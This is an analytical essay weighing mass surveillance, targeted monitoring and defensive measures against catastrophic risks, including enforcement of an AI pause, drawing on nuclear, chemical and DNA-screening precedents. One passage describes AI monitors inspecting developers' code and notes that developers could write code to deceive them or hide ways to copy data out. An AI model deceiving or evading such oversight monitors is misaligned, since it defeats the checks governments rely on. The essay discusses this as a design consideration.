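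Kapoor and Narayanan say the American government has done little for resilience, partly because it requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. An executive order restricting a few companies is much easier to issue. The lack of progress is a serious problem for their proposal, because letting dangerous models spread is no safer until the defences exist.

People in this debate often want both approaches. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) proposes adaptation as a complement to controls on which systems developers build and how those systems spread. Buterin would also accept a temporary pause if legal liability proved too weak. He wants governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips, but not consumer devices, would stop working unless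 three international bodies all signed a new permission each week. He regards this as a stopgap, because he expects laptops to be able to do what supercomputers could do about five years earlier.

### When attack stays cheaper than defence

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), the MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against. They expect companies to release highly capable open models if governments don't intervene, and expect such models to help people make these weapons.

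An attacker who knows the defences can choose a germ to get around them. In a population without immunity, one case of measles typically infects 12 to 18 people. The filters and masks that cut the average from 3 to 0.96 would cut the measles figure only to between 4 and 6, so measles would keep spreading. An attacker could also release several germs at once or choose one that spreads before anyone feels ill.

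An attack can be far cheaper than the defence against it and still fail, because a society is far richer than any small group of attackers. One per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity was about $1.35 trillion in 2019. If an attack cost $100,000, a defence could cost 13 million times as much without exceeding that sum. The defenders' main difficulty is the number of possible attacks. Air filters are good value because they work against almost any airborne germ, including ones nobody has identified. A vaccine against a single strain gives much less protection for the money.

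Some weapons may have no practical defence. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and metal, people might have to abandon cities and live far apart, which would itself be a disaster. Bostrom's argument is about weapons like this, so evidence that patches and filters work against known threats does not refute it.

Defence and monitoring also overlap. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *To defend against malicious AI* (2025) proposes AI systems that learn what is normal, then flag and contain anything unusual. Their training data would include phishing emails, credit-card fraud and dangerous DNA designs. To recognize fraud, such a system also has to examine honest customers' payments. Toner recommends screening DNA orders, as do Kapoor and Narayanan, and this is a form of targeted monitoring. These authors therefore accept some monitoring, as long as it covers particular systems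 and materials rather than everything a person does.

### The danger of permanent dictatorship

Bostrom accepts that a surveillance system built for good reasons could itself lead to a catastrophe. His critics add that governments have already killed people on a comparable scale within single countries. Between 1975 and 1979, the Khmer Rouge caused the deaths of about a fifth of Cambodia's population. A world government that did the same everywhere would exceed Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for the devastation of civilization. Malicious people would also have a strong reason to join the agency that ran the system, or to hack it.

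The worst case is lock-in, where a harmful regime becomes impossible to remove. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the elite split, the population revolted or another country defeated them. A world government would have no foreign enemies. With good enough AI, it could detect plots early and would need fewer people to carry out its orders.

East Germany's example suggests that surveillance has been limited until now by its reliance on people. The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, used informers who spied on their friends, neighbours and colleagues. In the 1980s they made up about 1 per cent of the population. A worldwide system with the same share would need over 80 million informers, and any of them might refuse, lie or change sides. AI systems could do much of that work without any informers.

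East Germany's regime collapsed in 1989 despite the Stasi, which is some evidence that heavy surveillance does not make a government permanent. But East Germans could escape through neighbouring countries, and the Soviet Union decided not to send troops to save the regime. People under a world government would have nowhere to go, so the collapse is less reassuring about global surveillance than about surveillance in one country.

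Enforcing an AI pause carries some of this risk too. On a scale of low, middling and high, Barnett and Scher rate the danger of bad lock-in as middling for the halt they favour, the same as for leaving AI mostly to private companies. They rate it as high if the US government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide. These ratings are judgements without probabilities attached, but they show that even supporters of a halt do not think it avoids this danger.

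### What surveillance has done to people's behaviour

Surveillance may also do harm even if no tyrant takes over. People may avoid unusual ideas if they know someone is watching, and they may trust each other less.

The best evidence on trust comes from East Germany. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2019) studied whether the number of local Stasi informers still affected people after reunification in 1990. They could not simply compare places with many and few informers, because the Stasi might have recruited more where people already distrusted the state. They used the way the Stasi was organized to get around this problem.

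In each of East Germany's 15 administrative districts, the Stasi office decided how intensively to spy, while the central government set most other policy. The economists therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border, which were similar in many ways but could have very different numbers of informers. To reduce the influence of local conditions further, they predicted each county's number of informers from the average in the rest of its district.

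They found that an increase of one standard deviation in informers per head, which is more than a third of the average, lowered trust in strangers by 0.1 of a standard deviation. People's monthly income was 84 euros lower, or about 1,000 euros a year, and they spent 1.4 percentage points more of their time unemployed. They were also less interested in politics and less likely to be self-employed. The version published in 2021 reports the same pattern of lower trust and income.

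These effects are moderate for each person, but they lasted long after the Stasi had gone. The study compares heavier and lighter spying within one dictatorship, so it does not measure what would happen if a democracy introduced surveillance. East Germans also had a particular reason to distrust one another, since any friend might be an informer. Cameras and software might damage friendships less but damage trust in the government just as much. A register of AI chips has very little in common with informers or with cameras and software.

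Research on democracies has concentrated on June 2013, when newspapers began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The documents revealed large-scale monitoring of the internet. The law on what people could read had not changed, but people now knew much more about who might be watching.

*Chilling Effects* (2016), by Jonathon Penney, tracked monthly views of Wikipedia articles for 32 months around the first disclosures. The articles covered 48 topics that the US Department of Homeland Security tracked on social media, including al-Qaeda and dirty bombs. According to Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified*, average monthly views fell by 526,614, or about 19.5 per cent, which implies a fall from around 2.7 million to 2.2 million. Press reports also put the drop after the disclosures at almost 30 per cent.

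Interest in terrorism might have been fading anyway, especially since the Boston Marathon bombing was only two months earlier. Penney therefore also examined articles about US security forces, which readers probably considered safer to look up. Views of those articles fell much less, according to *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations*, a Reuters story on AzVision. This supports his explanation without proving it, because interest in the two subjects can change for different reasons.

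An earlier study, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2014) by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, found a smaller effect. It used Google data on 282 search terms in eleven countries, and independent raters judged how sensitive each term was. After the disclosures, people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government. News reports put the fall at about 5 per cent, and Techdirt describes it as short-lived. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the change "small but definite" and took it to be limited to the United States. The paper's abstract, however, describes an effect across countries.

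Both studies suggest that some people stopped looking up legal information because they thought the government might notice. Neither shows how many good ideas or political arguments were lost. The studies are most relevant to proposals to check what people ask AI systems. A long pause might require scanning every request for signs of forbidden AI research, which could discourage a student from asking innocent questions about machine learning. Counting the chips in a data centre should not discourage its customers in this way.

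### Could structured transparency prevent abuse?

Bostrom proposes structured transparency to guard against abuse. Such a system needs several parties' consent to operate and shows each party only what its task requires. An airport scanner limits what staff see in a similar way, letting them check bags for weapons and open only those that look suspicious.

Cryptography can do something similar with data. Suppose the police want to know whether the same phone was near several crime scenes. They could collect the numbers of all the phones that connected to the masts near each scene, but most of those phones would belong to innocent people. Computer scientists have developed a way to compare the lists while they are encrypted, so that the police see only the numbers that appear on every list.

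Nielsen asks whether a whole surveillance system could work on such principles. He calls the idea "provably beneficial surveillance", though by "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, not literal mathematical proof. The system would suppress catastrophic risks and protect liberty at least as well as the law does today. He argues that governments have usually designed surveillance with little outside oversight, so there should be plenty of room for improvement. He is surprised that Apple, Google and the NSA, which have so much information about individuals, have done them relatively little harm.

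That record is only mildly encouraging. As Nielsen acknowledges, Apple has no power of life and death over him. A government that imprisoned its critics could do far more harm with the same data.

AI could take structured transparency further by replacing human inspectors. An AI monitor would run on a sealed computer, read the private data and give one of a few permitted answers, such as "no violation" or "investigate". The operators would then erase everything it had learned, including trade secrets that a human inspector could not forget on command, and start the next inspection from a clean copy.

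An AI monitor could be useful for an AI pause. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would both see a developer's code before approving a large training run. Instead, an AI monitor that both governments had tested could read the code for them and report only whether the run broke the rules. If it gave one yes-or-no answer a day, it could reveal at most 365 bits in a year, or fewer than 50 letters of plain text, so neither country could use it to steal much of a training method.

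A short answer can still do a lot of harm. The answer to "Does this person oppose the president?" also takes a single bit. Limiting what the monitor reports protects the rest of a person's data, but it does not stop a government from asking a harmful question. Somebody has to control the list of permitted questions, and that is a matter of law and politics.

Requiring several parties to agree to a search makes abuse harder. If three independent bodies each had a 10 per cent chance of falling under a dictator's control, the chance that all three would do so would be only 0.1 per cent. But one regime might well capture all three together, in which case the risk would be much higher. The requirement also makes the system less reliable. If each body had a 5 per cent chance of failing to respond in an emergency, there would be a 14 per cent chance that at least one would fail and block the search.

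The monitor could also make mistakes, and a developer might write code to deceive it. Governments would need to verify that neither the program nor the chips it ran on contained a hidden way to copy data out, which is difficult when rival states do not trust each other's hardware. If developers cannot yet guarantee that advanced AI does what they intend, they also cannot guarantee that an AI monitor will.

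Wiping the monitor's memory leaves its sensors in place. A later government could keep the cameras, stop erasing the data and replace the program with one that looks for dissidents. This risk is much smaller for a monitor that tracks only the activity of chips in registered data centres, because a dictator who took it over would learn how the chips were being used but very little about anyone's private life.

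## How reliable prevention must be, and whether mass surveillance could achieve it

Defence can limit the damage from many attacks, but someone still has to stop those that a society could not survive. Bostrom wants the police to do this with "extremely high reliability". The reliability needed depends on how many people attempt such attacks and how many successful ones civilization can withstand.

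Suppose that N people are both willing and able to carry out an attack. Each of them tries in a given year with probability p, and the police and other safeguards stop a fraction q of the attempts. On average, Np(1 − q) attacks then succeed each year. If the attackers act independently, the chance of at least one success is about

1 − e^(−Np(1 − q)).

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which is Bostrom's rough figure, N would be about 8,000 today. Suppose all of them try every year, so that p = 1, and civilization can absorb 100 successes a year. A q of 98.75 per cent would keep the average at 100, but nearly half of all years would exceed that limit. A 99 per cent chance of staying within the limit in any one year requires a q of about 99 per cent.

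The requirement is far stricter if one success is fatal. To keep the yearly risk under 1 per cent, q must exceed 99.9998 per cent, which means missing no more than one attempt in about 800,000. Even then, a risk of 1 per cent a year compounds to 63 per cent over a century.

The table shows how the required interception rate changes with the number of attempts and the damage from each. The last column gives the rate that keeps the yearly risk under 1 per cent.

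| Attempts a year | Civilization can absorb 100 successes | Civilization can absorb ten | One success is fatal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 98.75% | 99.875% | 99.9999% |
| 100 | None needed | 90% | 99.99% |
| 10 | None needed | None needed | 99.9% |

With ten attackers, a society that can survive 100 successful attacks doesn't need to stop anyone, but a society that a single success would destroy still has to stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts.

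Setting p at 1 is also pessimistic, because the police would jail many of the people they caught. If people stay in the residual for 40 years on average, a stable group of 8,000 gains only about 200 new members a year. The first year would be by far the most dangerous, because once the police had caught most of the original 8,000, they would face about 200 attempts a year. They would have to stop half of those if civilization could absorb 100 successes, or 99.995 per cent if a single success would be fatal.

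### Combining imperfect defences

Michael Levi (2007), in *On Nuclear Terrorism*, argues for combining security for nuclear material with police work, intelligence and border controls, rather than looking for a single perfect defence. He accepts that each of these measures will sometimes fail.

According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch*, Levi argues that nuclear terrorists need luck, because they have to obtain the material, move the weapon and set it off, and the authorities can defeat them at any one of these stages. This was a reply to the IRA, which said after failing to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984 that "we only have to be lucky once", while its enemies would always have to be lucky.

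If the defences work independently, multiplying the shares of attempts that get past each one gives the share that gets past them all. Five layers that each stop half of all attempts would together let through ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or about 3 per cent. Seven such layers would stop more than 99 per cent, which is enough for the case with 8,000 attackers and 100 tolerable successes. If a single success were fatal, defenders would need 20 layers.

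Modest security improvements at each stage of a plot can also make the whole plot much less likely to succeed. A group with an 80 per cent chance of completing each of four stages has a 41 per cent chance of completing them all. If better security cuts the chance at each stage to 60 per cent, the overall chance falls to 13 per cent.

Real defences are rarely independent, because an attacker skilled enough to get past one is more likely to get past the next. Suppose half the attackers are clumsy and each layer stops 90 per cent of them, while the other half are skilled and each layer stops only 10 per cent. Any single layer would stop half of all attackers, but five layers together would let through about 30 per cent, almost all of them skilled. If the layers were independent, only about 3 per cent would get through. A corrupt official who can switch off several layers at once creates the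 same problem.

Layers of defence can also reinforce each other, because avoiding one can expose attackers to another. The September 11 hijackers avoided having to smuggle bombs past airport detectors by using the aircraft as weapons. But this meant sending men to flight schools, which an FBI memo had recommended monitoring more closely. If officials had acted on the memo, the plotters would have faced that closer monitoring.

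A high chance of failure may deter even people who do not fear punishment. *Using Murphy's Law Against Nuclear Terrorists*, William Potter's review of Levi's book, highlights the finding that many terrorist groups, including al-Qaeda, avoid operational risks. Their members may be willing to die, but not in an operation that achieves nothing, so for such groups raising q also lowers p.

Potter repeats Levi's comparison of uranium smuggling with cocaine smuggling. According to US estimates for 2004, cocaine leaving South America for the United States had a 35 to 70 per cent chance of getting there. A drug cartel can accept such losses because it sends many shipments. A group with enough uranium for only one bomb might not take the risk.

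The political scientist Graham Allison takes the opposite side in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, arguing that the consequences would be so terrible that a 1 per cent likelihood calls for much the same response as a 20 per cent one. This is a good reason to take small risks seriously, but the difference between 1 and 20 per cent still matters to a government deciding how much freedom to give up, and for testing the forecasts. MIT Technology Review's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of Nuclear Terrorism* reports that the bomb designer Richard Garwin told Congress in 2007 that the chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city was 20 per cent a year. If he had been right and the risk had stayed constant, the chance of reaching late 2026 without one would have been between 1 and 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been 82 per cent.

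The absence of an attack does not show which defences worked, or whether anyone came close to carrying one out. Potter also complains that Levi never specifies which lesser threats governments should focus on and largely ignores the thousands of smaller nuclear weapons in American and Russian arsenals.

Layered defence also depends on a plot having several stages. Bostrom's extreme case is a thermonuclear bomb that anyone could make at the kitchen sink in an afternoon. Its maker would not need rare materials, a smuggling route or a specialist, so defenders would lose those chances to stop the plot. Levi's approach suits weapons that are difficult to make, so it weakens the case for mass surveillance against nuclear terrorism but doesn't answer Bostrom's worry about weapons that are easier to make.

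### How many people would try

Nobody has counted the apocalyptic residual. Bostrom points to hackers, some of whom have shut down vital city services to extort money, while others attack out of political conviction or curiosity. He thinks far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon, but some would, for similar reasons.

Airline pilots provide a rough check, since any of them could kill a planeload of people. Investigators have attributed at least five airliner crashes since 1980 to a pilot's deliberate actions, including the Germanwings crash that killed 150 people in 2015. If about 200,000 airline pilots were working in a typical year, roughly one in two million deliberately crashed an airliner each year. The same rate among six billion adults would produce about 3,000 attacks a year, which is not far from Bostrom's figure.

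This estimate could easily be ten times too high or too low. Some of these pilots apparently wanted mainly to kill themselves, and someone willing to kill 150 strangers in the process might not want to kill a million. On the other hand, airlines screen their pilots, and the general public includes people who would fail that screening.

People who are willing to carry out an attack must also be able to. Aum Shinrikyo was rich and had contacts in the Russian biological weapons world, but it feared that bringing in more experts would expose it, and its anthrax attack failed.

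The open models that worry Barnett and Scher could increase N by giving such groups expertise without new recruits. If a group used a model running on its own computer, the police would also lose one of their best chances of catching it, which is that a recruit gets frightened and informs. How much this matters depends on whether expertise is what the attackers lack. Levi compares nuclear instructions to a car manual, which does not enable its owner to build a car in a garage. AI advice would be little help to a group that could not get uranium, but it might greatly help one that already had a laboratory and suitable germs.

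### The base-rate problem

Mass surveillance would have to find a few thousand plotters among eight billion people. Suppose there are 8,000 and it catches them all, while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of innocent people each year. It would flag 8 million innocent people, or 1,000 for every plotter. If there were only ten plotters, it would flag 800,000 innocent people for each one.

This is the base-rate problem. When a system searches for something very rare, even a low error rate makes nearly all its alarms false. Arresting everyone this system flagged would lock up ten times as many innocent people for each plotter as Bostrom thinks the public would accept after losing several cities.

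But the police could check each alarm before arresting anyone. If an officer could dismiss a false alarm in ten minutes by watching the video, about 800 full-time officers could handle 8 million a year. The base-rate problem is much worse when each alarm requires weeks of investigation, or when a flagged person loses a job or cannot board a plane in the meantime.

But an error rate of 0.1 per cent a year would be extraordinarily low for a device that monitors people continuously. If Bostrom's freedom tag made one judgement a minute, it would make more than 500,000 a year about each wearer. To stay within 0.1 per cent, it could raise a false alarm only about twice in a billion judgements.

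If each wearer set off one false alarm a day and each alarm took ten minutes to check, the system would need nearly 290 million officers. At $10 an hour, each check would cost $1.67, so even one false alarm per wearer every four days would use up Bostrom's illustrative budget of $140 per person per year, leaving nothing for the tag itself.

In a note, Bostrom suggests sending each suspicious clip, without names, to 100 randomly chosen citizens and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them think it needs investigation. If each viewer independently had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting an innocent person, the vote would dismiss about 97 per cent of the false alarms, reducing 8 million to around 225,000.

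It would also dismiss some real plots. If a plotter disguised the work so well that each viewer had only a 15 per cent chance of noticing anything wrong, about one such plot in 18 would fail to get ten votes. That might be acceptable if civilization could survive many successful plots, but not if the police could miss only one attempt in 800,000. Any extra check that can clear an innocent suspect creates this trade-off, because it can also clear a plotter.

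### How well bulk data collection has worked

The National Research Council's *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), the main American study of these problems, examined data mining, which uses software to search large databases for useful patterns. It concluded that automatically identifying terrorists in this way was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Most unusual behaviour is harmless, so the software would produce far more false leads than investigators had time to check.

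Banks use similar methods successfully against fraud, but they have many confirmed cases to learn from and can usually clear up a false alarm by contacting the customer. Counterterrorism analysts have few confirmed cases and cannot tolerate many misses.

The National Research Council committee did think data mining could help investigators decide where to look, especially when they searched for patterns from earlier attacks. It also described how software could reduce false alarms by looking for suspicious groups instead of individuals, since terrorists with ambitious plans usually work together. Looking for groups would not help much against Bostrom's Type-1 vulnerability, where one person acting alone may be enough to cause mass destruction.

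Inferring people's intentions from their behaviour looked even less promising. The committee found the best scientific support for detecting simple emotions, weak support for detecting deception, and none for detecting terrorist intent. It judged suspicious purchases and relevant training to be less subjective warning signs than what a person reads or who their friends are. Governments can often monitor such purchases and training without watching everyone.

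The NSA's collection of phone records later provided a practical test. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the NSA gathered nearly all the call records of certain American phone companies. The records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what the callers said. Analysts started with a number they had reason to link to terrorism and followed its contacts for up to three steps. If each number had been in contact with 100 others, three steps could cover a million numbers.

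The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent US agency, reviewed the programme with access to classified material. According to its chairman's testimony to Congress, *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the programme had arguably helped to identify one previously unknown terrorism suspect. He was not planning an attack, and the FBI might have found him anyway. The records had sometimes provided extra leads on known suspects or shown that a foreign plot had no American connection. Two of the board's five members disagreed with parts of its analysis.

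A successor programme did little better. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report* (Setzer, 2020) summarizes the board's findings for 2015 to 2019. Intelligence reports cited the call records 15 times, but only two gave the FBI information it did not already have. After one, agents checked a person and took no further action. The other led to a foreign intelligence investigation.

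Britain's Independent Bulk Powers Review reached a more favourable conclusion in 2016. The lawyer David Anderson and his team examined some 60 case studies, according to Engadget's *Review concludes UK bulk surveillance powers are necessary* (2016). Anderson found a proven operational case for three powers: intercepting communications in bulk, acquiring records about them, and holding large sets of personal data. He thought the case for a fourth, hacking many devices at once, was not yet proven. The campaign group Liberty (2021) objected that he had too little time, and asked for a new review to fully test narrower alternatives.

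British agencies used their bulk data more routinely than American agencies did, which may explain why Anderson found the British data more useful. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to search bulk communications records in 2015, whereas searches under the American Section 215 programme started from about 300 phone numbers in a year. Most of the American records therefore played no part in any search.

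Another American programme, under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, has a stronger record but is much narrower. It collects the communications of about 350,000 foreigners abroad, or one in 23,000 people worldwide, according to the *One-Page Fact Sheet* (2026) from Democrats on the House intelligence committee. In 2025 it contributed to 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence brief, according to Bloomberg Government's *Expiring Spy Law Has Key Role in Trump's Daily Brief, Board Says* (2026). That figure measures how often officials used the information, not how many attacks they stopped. The figure comes from a report by the oversight board's staff, issued when the board had only one member, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

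Under Section 702, agencies also collect messages from Americans who communicate with the targets. But the agencies have to choose a target first, so the program's usefulness is better evidence for targeted monitoring than for mass surveillance.

None of these programmes resembled a freedom tag, whose camera could film someone assembling a weapon, which phone records cannot show. The poor results of Section 215 show that collecting data on nearly everyone need not reveal plots, but they do not show that continuous video would fail.

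### What AI could improve

The National Research Council published its study long before today's AI, when software handled free text, video and audio badly. The study described this as an obstacle because most information about terrorists came in those forms. AI models can now read a message, transcribe a conversation and describe what someone in a video is doing. Cheaper chips and better methods will make this kind of surveillance cheaper, just as they make an AI ban harder to enforce.

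A second obstacle is the lack of confirmed cases. Engineers could measure the false-alarm rate by trying the system on ordinary people, but they would have very few real plots for measuring how often it missed one. To be 95 per cent confident that it missed fewer than one attempt in 800,000, they would need about 2.4 million realistic tests without a miss. They could stage or simulate attacks, but a real attacker might do something that no tester had imagined.

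If the same software were used everywhere, one plotter could discover a movement or disguise that the AI misread, others could copy it, and the system might miss them all. Having different AI models check the same video would help only if they made different mistakes.

Even perfect software cannot detect attackers who are not under surveillance. If one successful attack would be fatal and there are 8,000 attackers, the system can leave out only about 10,000 people worldwide. That assumes attackers are no more likely than anyone else to avoid surveillance, though they would have the strongest reason to. A single small country that refused to take part would exceed the limit many times over. The officers could also be dangerous. At Bostrom's rate of one in a million, a force of a million officers would include, on average, one member of the apocalyptic residual.

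Other defences could stop some of the attempts that surveillance missed. If surveillance stopped 99.99 per cent of attempts and five independent layers of defence each stopped half of the attempts that reached it, only about one in 320,000 would succeed. That would be more than enough if civilization could survive ten successes a year. But if one success were fatal, the yearly risk from 8,000 attackers would still be about 2.5 per cent. Mass surveillance is therefore least likely to be enough in the case where Bostrom's argument for it is strongest.

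### How reliable an AI ban would have to be

For an AI ban, N is the number of organizations or people who could train a forbidden system. Suppose 50 organizations could afford to train one, and one in ten would try in secret each year. If a single success were fatal, inspectors would have to stop 99.8 per cent of attempts to keep the yearly risk under 1 per cent. If cheaper computing let 50,000 groups try at the same rate, inspectors would have to stop 99.9998 per cent.

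Most of these groups would not belong to the apocalyptic residual. Companies want profits and governments want power, so the threat of losing their chips, their money or their freedom could deter many of them. Better detection would then reduce both the number of attempts and the share that succeed.

Training also takes time, which gives inspectors more than one chance. By the MIRI team's figures, 100 H100 chips would need about four months to reach the limit in its draft treaty. If inspectors had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding the site each month, they would find 94 per cent of such sites in time. That is well below 99.8 per cent, but a few misses would not be fatal until better methods made runs of that size far more dangerous.

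## What controls on other dangerous technologies have needed

Governments already restrict nuclear material, nerve agents, synthetic DNA, drugs and homemade guns, and European politicians are arguing over whether companies should scan private messages for images of child abuse. A nuclear bomb needs material that very few plants can make. Chemical weapons and synthetic DNA also depend on specialized suppliers, though less heavily. Drugs, printed guns and image files are much easier to make or copy. If Bostrom is right about what makes surveillance necessary, governments should have managed with targeted monitoring for technologies that depend on a few plants or suppliers, and should have felt pressure to watch homes and personal devices to control the rest.

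### Nuclear weapons

A state can assemble a bomb in a small laboratory that outsiders would struggle to notice. Making the plutonium or highly enriched uranium for it is much harder to hide, because that takes large plants or gives off detectable emissions. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (David Allison and Stephen Herzog, 2025) explains that inspectors have therefore concentrated on this fissile material.

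Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check it. In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, or about eight a day worldwide, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

The inspectors work much like auditors. For each plant they calculate

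material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

The result is never exactly zero, because nobody can perfectly measure the plutonium in a pipe or a barrel of waste. The gap matters if it could hide enough material for a bomb. The agency's benchmark, which it calls a significant quantity, is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) says it aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium within a month. It allows itself three months for plutonium in used fuel and a year for low-enriched uranium, because a state would need longer to turn those into a weapon.

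Accounts alone would not meet these goals at the largest plants. If a plant extracts 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year from used fuel, a standard error of 1 per cent in its yearly balance is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Monthly balances would each have an error of about 7 kilograms, still almost enough for a bomb. Inspectors therefore also seal containers and install cameras where material has to pass. The seals and cameras are intrusive for the plant's staff, but hardly anyone else notices them.

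The worst failures of nuclear inspection involved sites that states had not declared. Iraq ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and its extent became known only after the 1991 Gulf War. Iran and Libya bought enrichment technology from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Syria was secretly building a reactor when Israel bombed it in 2007. In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found that their samples did not match the government's declaration, but they could not force it to explain. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

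Of these five states, only North Korea is known to have built a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. Inspections were only part of the cause, since American security guarantees also gave many states less reason to want a bomb.

Governments responded to the Iraqi failure by giving inspectors more access. More than 140 states have accepted an Additional Protocol that lets the IAEA visit undeclared locations and look for traces of nuclear material. In 2024 the agency could still draw conclusions for only 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The other 15 had old agreements that limit inspections in states with very little nuclear material.

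Inspectors can also find a problem that nobody manages to solve peacefully. By June 2025 they had counted about 440 kilograms of uranium in Iran enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States then attacked Iran's nuclear sites, so enforcement included air strikes even though the monitoring was narrow. In November 2025, the IAEA's director general said that inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but that the status of the enriched uranium needed urgent attention.

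Allison and Herzog think detection still has the advantage over concealment, but they worry that AI could replace scarce expertise and that 3D printing could shrink the factories a nuclear weapons programme needs. Detection, meanwhile, has usually improved only after a crisis. Their model of the race between detection and concealment uses assumed scores, and they do not present it as a forecast. If their worries are right, the nuclear choke point will weaken, though a bomb will still need fissile material.

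### Chemical weapons

Some ingredients of chemical weapons are also used to make pesticides, plastics or medicines, so restricting their supply is a less effective control. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has 193 member states. It sorts chemicals into three schedules according to their danger and their ordinary uses. Schedule 1 includes nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no peaceful use. A state may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total, for research and protection. Companies that handle more than set amounts of Schedule 2 or 3 chemicals must declare their plants.

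Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration and sometimes take samples. In a typical year before the Covid pandemic, they inspected 241 industrial sites, out of several thousand open to inspection, so many plants went years between visits. They also verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, a total of 72,304 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of it in July 2023.

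Undeclared weapons are again the weak point. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators concluded that its air force used sarin in 2017 and chlorine in several other attacks. Governments can forbid the use of chlorine as a weapon but cannot realistically track all of it, because waterworks all over the world use it. Any member of the convention may demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

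The convention's inspections are designed to catch states and large companies. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo shows how a small group could escape notice. It bought chemicals through front companies, built its own factory and released sarin in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. In March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing at least 13 people and sending more than 5,000 to hospital. The convention had not yet come into force, but because it relies on declarations, it would have had trouble detecting the sect's undeclared factory.

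The police found evidence against Aum without mass surveillance. People living near its compound complained of foul smells in July 1994, and by November the police had found residue from sarin in soil nearby. They were slow to act, partly because they were wary of investigating a religious organization. They finally planned a raid for 22 March, but Aum heard about it and attacked the subway two days earlier. Acting sooner on what they already knew would have helped more than collecting more data. This is some evidence against the need for mass surveillance, but only for weapons that require a factory and a large group, because someone working alone would have left fewer clues.

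Japan's response was also narrow. Parliament banned the possession of sarin within weeks, and a 1999 law let officials inspect the premises of groups that had committed indiscriminate mass murder. They have used it to monitor Aum's successors ever since.

### Synthetic DNA

Most laboratories that need a long piece of DNA order it from a company, which can compare the requested sequence with those of known dangerous germs and toxins before filling the order. In 2009 leading manufacturers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to screen sequences and customers, keep records and report suspicious orders, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

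Most customers who order synthetic DNA notice very little of the screening. Anyone who orders a "sequence of concern", one that could contribute to a dangerous germ or toxin, faces closer checks. The US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, recommends in *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* that suppliers verify each recipient of such DNA and that everyone involved record its transfer.

No attack with mail-order DNA is known, but few people may have tried one, so this is weak evidence that screening works. In a discouraging 2023 test, 36 of 38 suppliers sent fragments of the 1918 influenza virus to researchers led by Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had ordered them with the FBI's approval. The sales were legal because no American law required suppliers to screen.

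American policy has since become less certain. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes how the government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding. Under ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, federally funded laboratories could buy only from suppliers that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace this framework within 90 days. In September 2026, more than a year after the deadline, the government's page still had only a notice that the new framework would be posted there when available.

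The funding condition would not cover private buyers in any case. In its *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked for clearer authority from Congress to regulate sales outside federally funded research. In GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026), life scientists, security experts and former White House officials went further and called for compulsory screening and record-keeping.

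Benchtop synthesizers could remove the choke point, because they let a laboratory make DNA on its own premises without an outside company seeing the order. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* warns that attackers could use them in secret, and that neither national nor international rules adequately address the problem. American guidance recommends that manufacturers check their customers and that the machines screen sequences before making them.

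If these machines became as common as office printers, governments would have to rely on software inside many privately owned devices. American politicians are already considering this approach for guns.

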